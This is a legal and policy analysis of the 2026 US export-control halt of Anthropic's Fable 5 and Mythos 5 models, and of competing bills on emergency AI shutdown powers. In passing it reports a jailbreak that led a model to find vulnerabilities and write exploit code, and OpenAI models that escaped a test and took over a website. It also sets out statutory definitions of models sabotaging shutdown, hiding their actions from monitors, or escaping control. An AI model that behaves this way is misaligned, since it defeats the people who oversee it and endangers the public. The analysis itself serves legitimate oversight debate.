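At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He barred the company from letting foreign nationals use either model without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by midnight it had disabled both models worldwide.

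In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern. Officials had offered only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its faults. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Sacks thought the flaw serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. TechCentral reports that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability, so Anthropic may have played the problem down.

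The two sides settled the matter by negotiation. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Dario Amodei kept his distance, which Fortune (2026) reports helped reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on release standards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Organisations outside the United States still could not use Mythos 5, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

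MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* lists several concessions by Anthropic. The company added filters to block dangerous requests, although these would temporarily send some ordinary coding work to a weaker model. It also agreed to give the government access to models before release and to share what it learned about jailbreaks. Commerce obtained these concessions, which may all be sensible precautions, while it was keeping two of Anthropic's products off the market, and no law set out what the company had to do to bring those products back.

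### Which law Commerce used

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce can require a licence for exports that might threaten national security. He used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never issued one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government published neither the letter nor its reasons when it acted. Bloomberg obtained and published the letter four days later.

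The legal basis looks weak in several places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he applied it to foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked him whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public-notice process that the Act requires for such technology. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether rival models had the same abilities and what Anthropic must do to have the restrictions lifted.

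More basically, using a model may not count as exporting it. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends it a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

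Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. In response, the essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rule on releases to foreigners does not cover finished programs.

Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, thinks that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to the remote use of technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

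### Why the courts had little room

Commerce might well have lost in court, but Congress made it unlikely that a court would decide these questions. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a court set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or if the agency skipped a required step. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export-control decisions from those provisions. Civil penalties are an exception, and Commerce can impose them only after a hearing. Anthropic could therefore have obtained a hearing by defying the letter, but it would have risked a fine and prosecution.

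Commerce's rules let companies appeal many export decisions to the under secretary in charge of the export bureau. The decision stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. In this case, he would have been reviewing a letter that his superior had signed.

Anthropic could still have argued that Lutnick had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded his authority under the statute. A 2014 precedent would have helped. The president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind-farm projects near a navy site in Oregon, and Congress had barred courts from reviewing his decision. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., nevertheless ruled that the government had to show Ralls its unclassified evidence and let the company respond. A similar ruling would have given Anthropic a chance to respond, but would not necessarily have ended the halt on its models.

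Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The company, which had built its legal software on Fable 5, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling in the case was found.

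### The arguments for speed and against discretion

If the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks said, every hour of public access gave attackers another chance to use it, and a public hearing could have shown them how. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. He also said that an "is informed" letter did not require the review by other departments that a licence application usually gets. S&P Global's (2026) report on the hearing mentions no particular finding about Fable 5. The need for speed explains the first night better than the 17 days that followed, when officials had time to write down their reasons and publish whatever was safe to disclose.

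The Cato Institute objects that no law specifies how dangerous a model must be before the government can act, so a president could punish a developer for being "too woke" and claim the reason was national security. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not cooperate. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool", TechCentral reported.

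These threats affect arrangements that are supposed to be voluntary. On 2 June President Trump had ordered officials to set up a scheme under which developers could share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Asked what would happen if a developer stayed out, Kessler said companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal". OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Developers may not feel free to refuse after seeing Anthropic lose two models overnight.

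When Anthropic sued in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, described below, the government had to file its reasons in court. The Cato Institute therefore goes slightly too far when it says that a company cannot turn to the courts because the executive need not publish its reasons. But the Pentagon case did not involve the export act, so Cato's objection applies more strongly to another order like the one in June.

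### The Federal Trade Commission's slower route

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, works very differently. The inquiry into OpenAI that the Cato Institute mentions concerns the Hugging Face breach. Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed a wider inquiry covering several developers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

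The FTC's main tool in such an inquiry is the civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over documents, answer written questions or testify under oath. A company can ask the commissioners to narrow or withdraw a demand. If it still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to order compliance, because it cannot fine the company or seize the records itself. The company is in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. We found no public copy of a demand from the 2026 inquiry.

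The court's check is real but weak. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), judges have generally enforced a demand, even without proof of wrongdoing, if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. This would be a reasonable way for an AI regulator to get documents, since a judge's review adds delay but seldom blocks a sensible request. It would work poorly for stopping a dangerous model, because the FTC would have to seek an injunction in court or go through its own hearing process. Either way, it would have to show that the company had broken a law the FTC enforces, and a developer can produce a dangerous model without deceiving anyone.

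### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law, and it protects companies as well as people. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake that a better one would prevent, and what the government would lose by using the better procedure.

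Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a judge applies this test to an AI developer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and announced that he was declaring it a risk to the military's supply chain.

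Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic had a great deal to lose, because the measures damaged its reputation and shut it out of federal work. The risk of a mistake was also high, because the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A short exchange of letters beforehand would have exposed the error.

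Lin accepted that the government may sometimes act first and explain later. For example, a suspected terrorist group that was warned of an asset freeze would move its money. But officials must show why the particular case is urgent, or else give notice, share their unclassified evidence and allow at least a written reply. The ruling is one district judge's decision, and a narrower case about a different Pentagon rule was still pending in Washington at the time, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

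Commerce had a better claim to urgency in June, because Fable 5 was already on the market and an attacker could have used the jailbreak at any moment. According to Sacks, Anthropic also had some warning. But if officials had time to ask the company to fix the flaw, they could probably also have sent it a page describing the evidence.

### Suspending a chief executive at once

Suppose Congress created an AI safety agency that could enter a frontier developer's premises without warning, fine its chief executive, and suspend him immediately if it had good evidence that he had lied about a dangerous model.

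The immediate suspension would probably stand if a hearing followed quickly. The closest precedent is *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). The FDIC had suspended James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, after a grand jury charged him with making false statements to the agency. He was entitled to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days after that. The Supreme Court accepted that his job was property the Constitution protected but unanimously upheld the suspension. It reasoned that the public had a strong interest in maintaining confidence in banks, and that the grand jury's charges gave some assurance that the suspension was not baseless.

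A chief executive suspended under the AI law would have a better argument than Mallen had, because no grand jury would have examined the evidence, only the agency seeking his suspension. Congress could make up for this by requiring a judge to review the evidence within a day or two, or by letting the executive ask a court to lift the suspension, as a suspended banker can.

An open-ended suspension would be constitutionally doubtful. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court let the state suspend him before a hearing but found the law unconstitutional as applied to him, because it did not assure him a prompt hearing afterwards. A fixed deadline for the hearing would protect the AI law against that objection and keep a suspended executive from waiting nearly three years, as David Geisen did after the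 Nuclear Regulatory Commission banned him.

Congress should also define the grounds for suspension narrowly. Lying to the regulator about a test result is a fairly definite charge that the agency can support with documents. A power to suspend anyone who "endangers the public" would be much harder to defend, because neither the accused officer nor a judge could tell what the officer had to disprove.

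### Fines and early lawsuits

The agency's power to fine the chief executive is more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than its power to suspend him. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot fine someone for securities fraud without giving them the right to a jury trial. The Commission had imposed a $300,000 fine through its own hearing process. The Court objected because fraud cases were traditionally heard in court and the fine was a kind of punishment that courts traditionally imposed.

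A fine for lying about a dangerous model is much like a fine for fraud, so the agency would probably have to seek it before a jury. The agency would have a better chance of imposing a fine itself when someone fails to report an incident on time. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let officials fine employers without a jury for breaking new workplace-safety rules, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision.

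A suspension does not make the executive pay the government, so *Jarkesy* does not directly apply. The executive could still argue that losing his post is a punishment. The Seventh Circuit's August 2026 decision to uphold the FDIC's in-house process helps the agency against that argument, though Harry Calcutt's demand for a jury is still before the Sixth Circuit. The safest design would let the agency suspend an executive but require it to go to court for a fine.

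The chief executive might not have to wait for the agency's decision before suing. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let the company argue in federal district court, before the FTC had ruled, that the agency's structure was unconstitutional. The justices reasoned that a later appeal could not undo the harm of going through an unlawful proceeding. The ruling covers challenges to an agency's structure, so it would not help an executive who argues only that the agency has its facts wrong. A lawsuit also does not stop the agency unless a judge orders it to stop.

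Congress can limit such lawsuits if it says so clearly. The banking statute bars courts from interfering with most of the regulators' orders except through the routes it provides. An AI law could do the same, but a suspended executive would then need a quick way to challenge the suspension in court. A law that blocked both such lawsuits and that challenge would invite the due-process claim that a prompt hearing is meant to prevent.

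### Who controls the regulator

On 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, the Supreme Court gave the president more control over regulators such as the FTC. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, although the law allowed commissioners to be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the justices ruled for him by six to three. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such officials from dismissal, as Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) explains. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be free to dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

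He suggested that the Federal Reserve was different, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In a separate ruling, the Court found that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case when Trump dismissed her for cause, the National Constitution Center reports. But an AI regulator that inspects companies and suspends their executives would clearly be using executive power, so Congress probably could not protect its head from dismissal.

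The agency could still lawfully suspend a chief executive, but the president could dismiss a regulator who refused to do it. This makes the Cato Institute's worry about political punishment more serious than it would have been under *Humphrey's Executor*. It is also a reason to have a judge, whom the president cannot dismiss, examine the evidence early.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes restoring some independence by giving the work to a private body like FINRA, which polices American brokers. Companies that supply computing power would fund it through a charge, which they would pass on to consumers. Most of its board members would come from outside the industry, and the president could not remove them. A government agency would approve its rules and hear appeals from its decisions. Thomas would leave major sanctions, such as suspending a model already in use, to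 that agency.

A private body would struggle to suspend a chief executive on its own. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers, from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private organisation probably could not hold such power without government review. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government agency would have to confirm the suspension before it took effect, and the president would control that agency.

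### Warrants and free speech

Surprise inspections are the most doubtful part of the imagined law, unless a judge can approve them. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with an Idaho businessman who refused to let a workplace-safety inspector in without a warrant. But the inspector could have obtained a warrant without evidence of a violation, by showing that he had chosen the business under a neutral plan, for example because of its industry. An AI regulator could get routine warrants on a similar basis.

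The Court makes an exception for industries with a long history of close regulation. In 2015 it counted only four: liquor, guns, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, although they need licences and must keep records. Frontier AI is a new industry with few rules of its own, so a court would probably not add it now. Congress could instead make access a condition of a licence to train powerful models, much as operators of nuclear plants must accept resident inspectors. That would be easier to defend in court, but developers could argue that Congress cannot make them give up their protection against searches to stay in business.

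In the hotel case, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the Court also said that a hotel must have a chance to ask a neutral official to review a demand for its guest register before it faces a penalty for refusing. Officers who feared tampering could guard the register in the meantime. An AI regulator could similarly order a developer to preserve its logs while a judge considered the demand, which would remove most of the need for surprise inspections.

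Developers may also object on free-speech grounds. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer might argue that decisions about how its model answers political questions deserve the same protection. The objection is weaker when an inspector privately reads the results of a cyberattack test, because the company does not have to express a view or publish anything. It would be much stronger if inspectors looked for political bias. The Cato Institute reports that the FTC already intends to act against companies whose models it considers ideologically biased, on the theory that such bias deceives consumers.

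A retaliation claim is a greater danger for the regulator. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, and she relied heavily on what officials had said and done at the time. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat, and his department kept negotiating with it afterwards. A suspended chief executive who had publicly criticised the administration would look for similar evidence. If he found it, the agency would have to show that it would have suspended him even if he had said nothing.

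## Three federal bills and who may order a stop

The Commerce Department halted Anthropic's models in June 2026 under an export law that Congress had not written for AI. Two U.S. House bills and a draft by Anthropic would give the government a specific power to halt AI models, but they differ on who would hold it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give it to the commerce secretary, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give it to the secretary of homeland security. Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a federal judge.

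### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. They drew it from a longer draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

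| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with Commerce |
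| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the same period | Hire a licensed verifier |

The count of operations includes fine-tuning and other later training. It excludes the computing a model uses when it answers, so a model like o1-mini could still fall below the threshold, as it probably would have under SB 1047.

A developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a dangerous model but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no auditor or verifier. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That is odd, because the bill tells them to consider efficiency gains, which let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

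The top tier is close to the small group of laboratories that OpenAI wanted national rules to cover. But OpenAI wanted the rules to depend on what a model can do, whereas the bill bases them on computing and money.

### Inspection by auditors and verifiers

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the scheme. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, and the bill does not require Senate confirmation.

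A large developer must publish a safety framework, which sets out how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. Each year an outside auditor checks whether the developer followed the framework. The auditor may see whatever records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to work on the premises and forbid it to take notes or copies. The audit must also cover whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework, but it does not have to assess whether the framework is good.

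That job falls to an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the under secretary. A very large developer must hire one to assess whether its precautions are adequate, including those for models it uses only internally. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. This test at least gives weight to improbable but enormous disasters, which the new definition of an unsafe banking practice tends to leave out. But nobody can yet measure the benefits or the risk with much confidence, and a verifier could excuse a serious danger by predicting large benefits.

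At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit the findings first. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about them, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The under secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time. The bill tells the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but does not itself oblige a developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations.

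The bill gives government staff no right of their own to enter a developer's offices or subpoena its employees. They can ask for the verifier's full report and supporting material, so most of what they learn about the company would come from a firm that the company chose and pays. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill requires a verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry. A verifier also loses its licence if a model it passed turns out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the flaw and the developer ignored its advice. That could work rather well, because the risk of losing its licence gives a verifier good reason to report its doubts. But the bill somewhat weakens this incentive by protecting verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

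Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If lives are in imminent danger, it must tell a law-enforcement agency within 24 hours. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that incidents like the escape of OpenAI's models should not stay "behind closed doors". The bill counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident but doesn't define loss of control. OpenAI might therefore have argued that its agents' takeover of a German website did not count.

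A developer that breaks these rules risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, must sue to obtain it, because the under secretary cannot impose it.

### The commerce secretary's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order can cover training, release or internal use, and can apply to any frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

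A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes to it by giving someone help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

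The word "imminent" limits the secretary less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which doesn't require the disaster itself to be near. On a literal reading, the secretary could halt a model today because it might help someone build a weapon next year. A court might read the word more strictly, but the drafters could remove the doubt by requiring the harm itself to be near.

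The secretary can issue a provisional order before completing the technical work. He must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing that there is no time. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the danger, give the preliminary grounds and state what would lead the secretary to lift it. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter in June did not describe the danger.

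The developer has ten days to request a hearing before the secretary or an official he chooses. The secretary must hand over all the information he relied on and show that the order is supported by "adequate evidence", the phrase the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for its immediate bans. He must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses seven days after his decision or 45 days after the order began, whichever is sooner. To keep the model off for longer, he must issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. He can renew it if he makes a fresh finding.

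A company that receives a final order can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge must set a timetable within ten days and can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. No court may review a provisional order before a final order is issued, unless the company argues that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) summarises the procedure as a hearing followed by review in court, which overstates the protection.

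If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court will ever decide whether he had good grounds. The June halt lasted less than three weeks, so it would have fitted within the 45 days. The secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but six weeks off the market would badly hurt a company he wanted to punish.

The bill does restrain the government in another way, by making section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials tried to use another law, the developer could sue at once. Had the bill been law in June, Commerce would have found it hard to rely on export controls as it did. It might still give a different reason for using them, for example that foreigners were obtaining controlled technology, and a judge would have to decide whether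 that was the real reason.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It covers a company that sells access to such systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would update these definitions every year.

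The bill requires the company to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down, but doesn't require a safety framework, auditor or verifier. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention these shutdown abilities. They should be easy to provide for a model that runs on computers the company controls, since Anthropic switched off two such models within hours in June. But once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot switch off other people's copies, and neither bill addresses this.

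The secretary of homeland security can order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. The AI Kill Switch Act counts an incident as covered if a model:

- sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- conceals its abilities or actions from a monitoring system;
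- causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through behaviour that its developer or operator did not intend; or
- escapes control.

Under the bill, a model escapes control when it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe ordinary errors. Yet the secretary cannot act on a danger that has not produced an incident, such as a jailbreak that criminals are about to exploit. The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have qualified as an incident.

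The definition also excludes anything during "structured testing". Lieu cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason to pass the bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports, so the company could argue that the bill would not have applied. The government could reply that the structured test ended when the models escaped their controlled environment. Congress should settle this question in the bill, because a test that goes wrong is one of the more likely ways for a model to escape.

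The company has 15 days to report a covered incident. That is much too slow for an emergency power, since the secretary cannot respond to an incident that only the company knows about. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would suit this bill better.

Homeland Security would have stronger powers to investigate than Commerce would under the FRONTIER Act. It could subpoena documents and question people under oath. Its officials could inspect a company's premises, although the bill mentions inspections only as a way to check that the company has obeyed an order.

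A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary must answer within five days, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. The request does not suspend the order. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no date for the order to expire and no deadline for the court. It does not require the secretary to give the company reasons, although Congress must receive a report on the decision. The FRONTIER Act protects developers better on all these points.

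Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Homeland Security would impose them itself after a hearing, so they would be open to the jury-trial objection that succeeded in *Jarkesy*.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no existing law guarantees that developers can shut down a model that has slipped out of control. That is a good argument for the duty to keep a working switch, but it does not settle who should be able to order its use. A sudden shutdown can also do harm if a hospital or power company depends on the model. The bill requires the developer to warn users where possible, and requires officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules. Foreign governments are uneasy too. Politico notes that Marco Rubio, the secretary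 of state, had asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The draft uses the same measure of disaster as the FRONTIER Act. According to The News International, it would require an imminent threat to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

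After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a judge is probably the only official in the process whom the president could not dismiss. Anthropic has an obvious interest in being harder to shut down, but that interest does not affect this argument for a judge.

Judges will usually know far less about AI than Commerce's specialists. In an emergency, a judge may hear only from the government and will probably hesitate to reject its account of a threat to national security. Going to a judge may help mainly by making officials write down their evidence and swear to it before they act.

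### One emergency under three procedures

Suppose that at 6 a.m. on a Saturday a researcher shows officials that a simple trick makes a popular model write working attacks on the controls of water-treatment plants. Criminals are already sharing the trick. The developer, which is large enough for both bills to cover, says the danger is exaggerated. On Sunday evening an attack closes plants in three cities and causes $150 million in damage.

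The table assumes that the ordinary rules of the federal courts would apply to Anthropic's draft. Under those rules, a judge can issue a temporary order after hearing only one side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once.

| Time | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 6 a.m. | The commerce secretary consults the under secretary and decides whether there is time to warn the developer | Homeland Security can subpoena records but cannot order a stop | Commerce's lawyers collect sworn statements |
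| Saturday, 9 a.m. | He serves a provisional order, and the developer must comply | The developer decides for itself whether to act | The lawyers are still writing |
| Saturday, 4 p.m. | The model is off | The model is still on | A judge suspends the model, or refuses for lack of evidence |
| Sunday, 9 p.m. | The order continues | Damage has passed $100 million, so the secretary can order a shutdown | If the judge refused, Commerce returns with proof of the attack |
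| Tuesday | The developer asks for a hearing | The developer's 48 hours to seek reconsideration run out | The developer can ask the judge to lift the order |
| Two weeks later | The secretary may still be considering his decision | The secretary has answered, or his silence counts as a refusal | The judge hears both sides or extends the order |
| Five weeks later | The secretary has decided, and the developer can sue if he has issued a final order | The appeals court may or may not have ruled | The judge has probably decided on a longer order |

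Going to a judge delays Commerce by seven hours here, or less if its papers are ready. That delay could matter, since an attacker may need only a few minutes with the model. It would have mattered less in June because, according to David Sacks, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw before Lutnick sent his letter. A refusal would be more serious than the delay. The judge may want more evidence than one demonstration and a phone call, and the public can use the model in the meantime. But going to a judge protects developers only if judges sometimes refuse.

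The AI Kill Switch Act suits rogue models much better than criminal users. If a criminal used a model to attack the plants, the Homeland Security secretary would have to wait for the damage before acting. The secretary could act before anyone was hurt if the model had begun the attack without anyone's instructions, because the bill would treat that as an escape from control.

The FRONTIER Act looks worst after the first weekend, because a developer may have to wait more than a month before it can sue. Anthropic's draft involves a judge from the start, and the AI Kill Switch Act apparently lets a developer go to the appeals court as soon as it receives the order. Congress could fix the FRONTIER Act without slowing the secretary down by making a provisional order lapse after a few days unless a judge finds adequate evidence for it.

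Early review by a judge would also help with doubts about the secretary's motives. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that House Democrats are investigating whether his family's links to holdings in the chipmaker Nvidia influenced Lutnick's handling of a data-centre company suspected of smuggling chips. The investigation may find nothing wrong. But Nvidia sells to most of the companies he could shut down under section 8, and a developer facing a shutdown would want someone else to look at the evidence.

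### What the bills would do to individuals

Neither House bill allows anyone to remove a developer's officers, though both apply to individuals in narrower ways. Of the federal proposals found by December 2026, only the bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar could force an officer out, because it imposes ten-year industry bans on people who build what it forbids. None of the proposals found gives a regulator a general power to remove officers.

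The FRONTIER Act makes it a crime to wilfully violate an emergency order, or to direct or induce someone else to do so. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. A chief executive who told engineers to keep a suspended model running could go to prison. But the crime requires an existing order, so an officer who hid the danger for months and then obeyed the order would have committed no offence under this section.

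The bill also forbids a developer from knowingly making false statements in the report it publishes with a new model. The penalty falls on the company, not on the person who wrote the statement. Existing law partly fills this gap by making it a crime for anyone to lie to a federal agency about something important. Prosecutors used that kind of charge against David Geisen, the manager at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and could use it against an officer who lied in a report to Commerce.

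No officer of the developer has to certify that its safety reports are true. Only the lead auditor and the verifier's lead partner must sign, and they depend on what the company shows them. After the Enron scandal, Congress made chief executives personally certify their companies' financial reports. A similar requirement for safety reports would make it easier to prove later what an officer had claimed to know.

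Section 8 might let the secretary go further, because an order can restrict the development or use of a model "by or with respect to particular persons". Those words could support an order that kept a named executive away from a dangerous model, although the drafters were probably thinking of users, such as the foreign nationals whom Lutnick's letter excluded in June. A bank regulator can similarly take lending decisions away from a manager without removing him. The secretary would have to find that the executive's involvement itself created an imminent catastrophic risk. The executive would keep his job and his authority over everything else, but he would have no hearing of his own, because only the developer can ask for one.

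The AI Kill Switch Act fines only companies. An officer might have to testify under oath, but would face no penalty under the bill for causing the incident.

The Sanders–Casar bill is much harsher. Besides the bans, it sets prison terms twice as long as the FRONTIER Act's, and it punishes reckless violations, whereas the FRONTIER Act punishes only wilful ones. But its penalties would be of little use against an officer who misled the government about a lawful model.

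Even without a statute, politicians can influence who runs a company. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November 2026, during a scandal over his links to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly, according to Lau and colleagues. If Congress let a cabinet secretary remove officers, a president willing to lobby a board could also tell the secretary to leave a friendly executive alone or target a hostile one.

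### Where the texts stood in December 2026

By September the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had six sponsors, three from each party, and was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It may not stay bipartisan. The main dispute is over its effect on the states. In June, Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had called an earlier draft's limits on state laws a "generational mistake". The July text narrowed those limits but still stops states from adding their own rules on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports. It does not mention state orders to halt a model, so a state could apparently still give its own officials that power.

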